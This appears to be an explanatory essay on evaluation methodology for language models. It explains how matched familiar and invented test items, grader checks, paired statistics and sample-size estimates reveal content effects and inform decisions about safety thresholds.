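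A program can also catch mistakes in the answer key. Kartáč and colleagues used a theorem prover, and its result differed from the key on an argument with two premises, that all animals are flightless and that all birds are animals. The conclusion, that no birds are not flightless, follows from these premises, but the key marked the argument as invalid. A model would have lost a point for reasoning correctly and gained one for judging the conclusion by its plausibility.

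*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two further checks when looking for changes in a model's behaviour. One is a null test, a comparison with no real effect to find. Here, evaluators could compare two unfamiliar versions with different invented names. If scores on those differ by 4 points, a 5-point gap between familiar and unfamiliar items is weak evidence of a content effect. The other is a positive control, a case with a known effect. For a syllogism test, evaluators could use Qwen2.5-32B with one-word answers. A design that found no bias there would probably miss it elsewhere.

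A comprehension check for the network items could ask whether the larkbox works when the tinwheel fails, which requires following only one link. If evaluators exclude an item because the model fails this check, they should also exclude its counterpart in the other form, so that both forms still contain the same problems.

### How can settings and graders create a false gap?

High reasoning effort helps only if the model can finish its answer. Berriche and colleagues found that one cybersecurity benchmark stopped each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reached a line break while it was still reasoning, so its answers came back empty. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points. A looser limit on output could still affect one form more than the other, since models sometimes need more tokens for unfamiliar material. Evaluators should count empty and unfinished answers separately for each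 form, and give both forms the same generous limits.

Graders can also introduce a gap between scores for true and false content. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had nine models turn lists of facts into sentences. Some lists were true, some were about fictional entities, and some were false statements about real ones. A grading model then rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully the sentences matched the list. With Kimi K3 as the grader, false lists scored 0.05 points lower than true ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview grading the same sentences, the difference was 0.18.

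An evaluation should hide from the grader which kind of list it is grading, because telling DeepSeek raised its scores by 0.15 and made it agree less with human graders. Hiding this isn't enough, since a grader can still react to the content. Kimi K3 wasn't told the kind of list, but it scored true lists 0.35 points higher than human graders did and false lists only 0.16 points higher. This difference of 0.19 is about four times the penalty measured from Kimi K3's scores, so the grader could have produced the whole effect.

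The risk of grading error is probably greatest for belief-conflicting items. Lee and colleagues found that graders were more likely to ignore a false reference answer when it named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. It is best to use answers that a program can check. Otherwise, people should grade a sample from each form, and the evaluators should compare the grader's errors between forms. The sample has to be fairly large. In MemoReason, Tighidet and colleagues compared their grader with a person on 200 answers and found no disagreements, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.8 percent. If such errors all fell on one form, they could account for more than half of a 3-point gap.

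### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 200 matched pairs, with these invented results:

| | Unfamiliar form solved | Unfamiliar form not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar form solved | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Familiar form not solved | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Accuracy is 90 percent on the familiar form and 84 percent on the unfamiliar one, a gap of 6 points. The error rate rises from 10 percent to 16 percent, a ratio of 1.6.

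Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the margin of error from the difference on each question. He compares two models on the same questions, but the method works equally well for one model on two forms of each question. Each pair scores +1 if the model solved only the familiar form, −1 if it solved only the unfamiliar form, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is (20 − 8)/200 = 0.06, or 6 points, and their standard deviation is 0.370. The standard error is 0.370/√200 = 0.026, or 2.6 points. The 95 percent interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 2.6, or about 0.9 to 11.1 points.

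An analysis that ignored the pairing would combine the standard errors of the two accuracies, 2.1 and 2.6 points, into √(2.1² + 2.6²), or about 3.3. The interval would run from −0.6 to 12.6 and include zero. Pairing narrows the interval because some problems are easy in both forms and some are hard in both, and comparing each problem with its twin cancels that variation.

McNemar's test addresses the same question using only the 28 pairs with different results. If content made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen 3.6 percent of the time. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer a version called mid-p because the exact test is too cautious. Mid-p gives the observed split half weight, which lowers the figure to 2.4 percent. To analyze all three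 forms together, evaluators can use repeated-measures analysis of variance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) applies it to several models at once and shows that with only two models it is equivalent to the paired test.

The result is still fragile. If the true gap is 6 points, a test of this size would detect it only about 62 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 300 pairs, and detecting a 3-point gap at the same rate would take about 1,200, assuming the same share of differing pairs.

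The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If many come from the same passage, one confusing passage can affect the results for several pairs. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. If it only doubled the standard error here, the interval would run from −4.3 to 16.3. The usual remedy is to resample whole passages when calculating the interval, as Tighidet and colleagues did.

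When an evaluation tests many models, some will show a gap by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that corrects for this. In a published ranking of nine models on 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after the correction.

### What if the two forms fall on either side of a threshold?

Suppose the developer has promised to add safeguards once a model reaches 85 percent. The model in the example scores 90 percent on the familiar form, which is above the threshold, but only 84 percent on the unfamiliar form. What the developer should conclude depends on the threat model.

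If the main concern is novices following published methods, the relevant score is the one on familiar material, because real users will have the real names and details. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 86 to 94 percent, entirely above the threshold. The developer should therefore add the safeguards now, even though the score on invented material is lower.

If the concern is a skilled group attacking a company's private software, the unfamiliar score is more relevant. It is below the threshold, but its interval runs from about 79 to 89 percent, so the test hasn't shown that the model falls short. Measuring an accuracy of 84 percent to within one point would take over 5,000 items. A developer claiming that the model is safe because it is not capable enough should compare the top of the interval with the threshold. By that rule, this model needs safeguards too, or at least more testing.

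A larger gap would separate the two cases. If the score on unfamiliar software had been 75 percent, the top of its interval would have been 81 percent. The developer could then say that the model falls short of the threshold on unfamiliar software, while still adding safeguards against the novices.

The threshold may also depend on content. The developer might have chosen 85 percent because experts score that on familiar problems, but the same experts might score only 80 percent on unfamiliar ones. The model, with 90 percent on the familiar form and 84 percent on the unfamiliar form, would then beat the experts on both, even though 84 percent is below the threshold. A threshold based on human performance therefore needs a human score for each form.

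### Is this practical?

Matched items take a lot of human time to produce. Each MemoReason passage, with its 12 questions, took about two hours of human checking, and the checkers didn't need expertise in a field such as virology. If a pair in a specialist field took three hours to write and check, 200 pairs would take 600 hours of expert time. Matching only 50 items would reduce this to 150 hours, but the margin of error in the example would grow to about 10 points, so the evaluation could detect only a large effect.

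Running each item several times takes less work than writing new ones. It reduces the noise from a model giving different answers to the same question, but not the noise from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, four runs per question halve the variance of the score, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

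Software can also generate some variants. Evolve-CTF, a tool by Honarvar and colleagues, automatically rewrites Python hacking challenges. Generated variants will contain mistakes if the material is of a kind that a program can't check. If 3 percent of the unfamiliar items were unanswerable and the familiar ones were all sound, that alone could produce a gap of nearly 3 points. At least two people independently reviewed each of MemoReason's templates and then settled their disagreements, which is a reasonable minimum.

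Publishing the templates creates a different risk, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Training on the unfamiliar form would shrink the gap without making the ability more general. Changing the names offers limited protection, since a model can learn to solve a template whatever names it contains. *Measuring what Matters* recommends keeping some items private. If the gap is small on the public templates and large on the private ones, the model has probably been trained on the public ones.

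The objection about realism is harder to answer. A test that takes place in an invented laboratory may leave out the details that made the real task dangerous, and the model may recognise it as a test. Real but obscure facts are a possible compromise. They keep a task realistic while reducing what a model can recall, but they can't be matched as exactly as invented ones. Kochelka and colleagues used local Czech and Slovak facts, and even the best of their nine models correctly labelled lists as true, fictional or false only 54 percent of the time (guessing would give about 33). Evaluators should still keep the familiar form, which is usually the closest to real use.

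### When is it worth the cost?

The full procedure is most useful when someone wants to generalize from a score beyond the questions tested, especially to new targets or new methods, and when the result is close to a threshold. It is also worth doing wherever programs can write and check the variants, as in logic, arithmetic and much of hacking, because it then takes little work.

Controlling for content adds much less when the threat involves only well-known material, or when a model is so far from the threshold that no plausible content effect would change the decision. A study that gives real users the real task doesn't need a matched version with invented content either, unless the developer wants to apply the result to a different task. In a field like virology, where each matched pair takes hours of expert time, a developer can sensibly run the ordinary test first, with good elicitation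 and a margin of error, and write matched items only if a content effect of 5 or 10 points could change its decision.
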